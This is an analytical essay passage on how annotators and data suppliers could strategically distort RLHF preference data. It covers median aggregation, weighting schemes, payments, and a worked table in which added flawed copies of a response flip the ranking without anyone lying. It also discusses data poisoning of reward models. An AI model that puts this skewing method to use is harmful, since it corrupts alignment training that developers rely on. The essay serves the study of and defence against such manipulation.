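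The first term is the loss from replacing the average with the median, and it may be too low. Its proof relies on the median approaching the average as the number of annotators grows, which holds for symmetric distributions but not skewed ones. In the college admissions example, suppose 80% of students give information about the Pell Grant a weight of −1 and the other 20% give it 10. The average is 1.2, so the information should appear, but the median is −1 however many students take part. The median protects the result from exaggeration by ignoring this minority's large stakes, whether they are real or invented.

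### Limits, weights and payments

Kim and colleagues, whose method gives each group's favorite response a share of the output, propose a weaker requirement that may be easier to meet. It limits how much a group can gain by lying. The probability that the policy gives a lying group's favorite response can't exceed γ₁ times the group's population share plus γ₂, where γ₁ and γ₂ add up to 1. If both are ½, a group of 20% can push its favorite to 60% at most. The closer γ₂ is to zero, the closer the limit is to the group's population share.

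Developers who collect feedback in many rounds can also change how much each annotator counts. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) analyzes annotators who misreport to sway the combined feedback. If developers average the reports, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Hao and Duan's method adjusts each annotator's weight over time so that honest reporting is optimal, and the total loss grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. They tested it in simulations. The method is designed to find the most accurate annotator, so it suits questions with a correct answer better than conflicts of values.

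Developers could instead pay annotators to answer honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes designed to elicit truthful opinions when nobody can check them immediately. The simplest, output agreement, pays people when their answers match. On contested questions, this gives annotators with a minority view a new reason to lie, because they earn more by guessing what the majority will say. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

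According to *Users as Annotators* (2025), most of this research assumes that the annotators are contracted professionals. Comparisons from ordinary users are cheaper, but users may care more than contractors about what the model later tells them. *Users as Annotators* proposes estimating the quality of each user's answers and using the estimates to filter or weight them.

Developers could search by computer for profitable lies before they adopt any of these rules. However, An and Du (2026) report in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that when researchers use this method to test neural networks trained to run auctions, a weak search can miss profitable lies that a stronger one finds.

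### Control over the responses

People who choose the responses or the pairs can change the ranking without anyone giving a false answer. In the worked example, a data supplier who prefers a can make it win by keeping c below a quarter of the draws. This changes the winner just as the 11 liars do.

Adding slightly worse versions of a response is more powerful. Suppose the supplier adds a version of c with a small flaw, so that every annotator ranks it immediately below c. The original c now has a rival that it always beats, whereas a beats the flawed version only 60% of the time and b beats it 90% of the time. If the supplier adds several versions, each slightly worse than the last, and all pairs appear equally often, the summed wins are:

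| Flawed versions of c | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 9.5 |

With nine flawed versions, c comes first, even though 60% of annotators prefer a to c and 90% prefer b to c. Every annotator has told the truth, so a developer looking for dishonest annotators would find none.

Weighting responses by how distinct they are, as in the remedy for clones, would prevent this. If all ten versions of c shared a third of the weight, the original's score could be at most 0.50, while b's would be 0.60. Without such weights, the same distortion could arise by accident if the language model produces many flawed variants of one answer.

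Research on data poisoning covers a broader threat, in which an attacker corrupts some fraction of the comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish it from their own subject because it examines how much damage corrupted data can do, whatever the attacker's motive. Methods that limit this damage could also reduce the effect of strategic lies, but they don't give annotators a reason to be honest. A check for false answers also wouldn't catch a supplier who skews the dataset by adding flawed copies.

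### Evidence of strategic labeling

It is much less clear whether annotators do any of this. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that annotators might misreport to promote narratives they favor, but they assume this behavior rather than measure it. Hao and Duan simulated their annotators, and Holliday and colleagues used neural networks as voters. Holliday and colleagues cite experiments on human behavior under the Borda count that Sebastian Kube and Clemens Puppe published in 2009, but those participants took part in elections, where the rule and the candidates are easier to see than in annotation work.

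Contractors have fairly weak reasons to manipulate a reward model. They usually don't know which other responses are in the dataset or how developers will combine the annotators' answers, and they may lose work if their answers look careless. Organized users with a political or commercial interest in a model's answers would have stronger reasons.

Strange patterns in annotators' answers don't prove manipulation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without a settled opinion or construct one on the spot. In two preference datasets, they found that annotators' inconsistencies leaned systematically in particular directions, which someone could easily mistake for a manipulation campaign. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful.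 Developers who filter out suspected manipulators can therefore change the result considerably, even if nobody was lying.

An experiment could distinguish strategic answers from confused ones. Researchers could randomly assign annotators to two groups and ask both to compare b and c. They would tell the first group that the model will learn to give one of these two responses, and the second group that a is also in contention. Nobody in the first group could gain by lying. If supporters of a chose c over b more often in the second group, that would be evidence that they were trying to influence the result.
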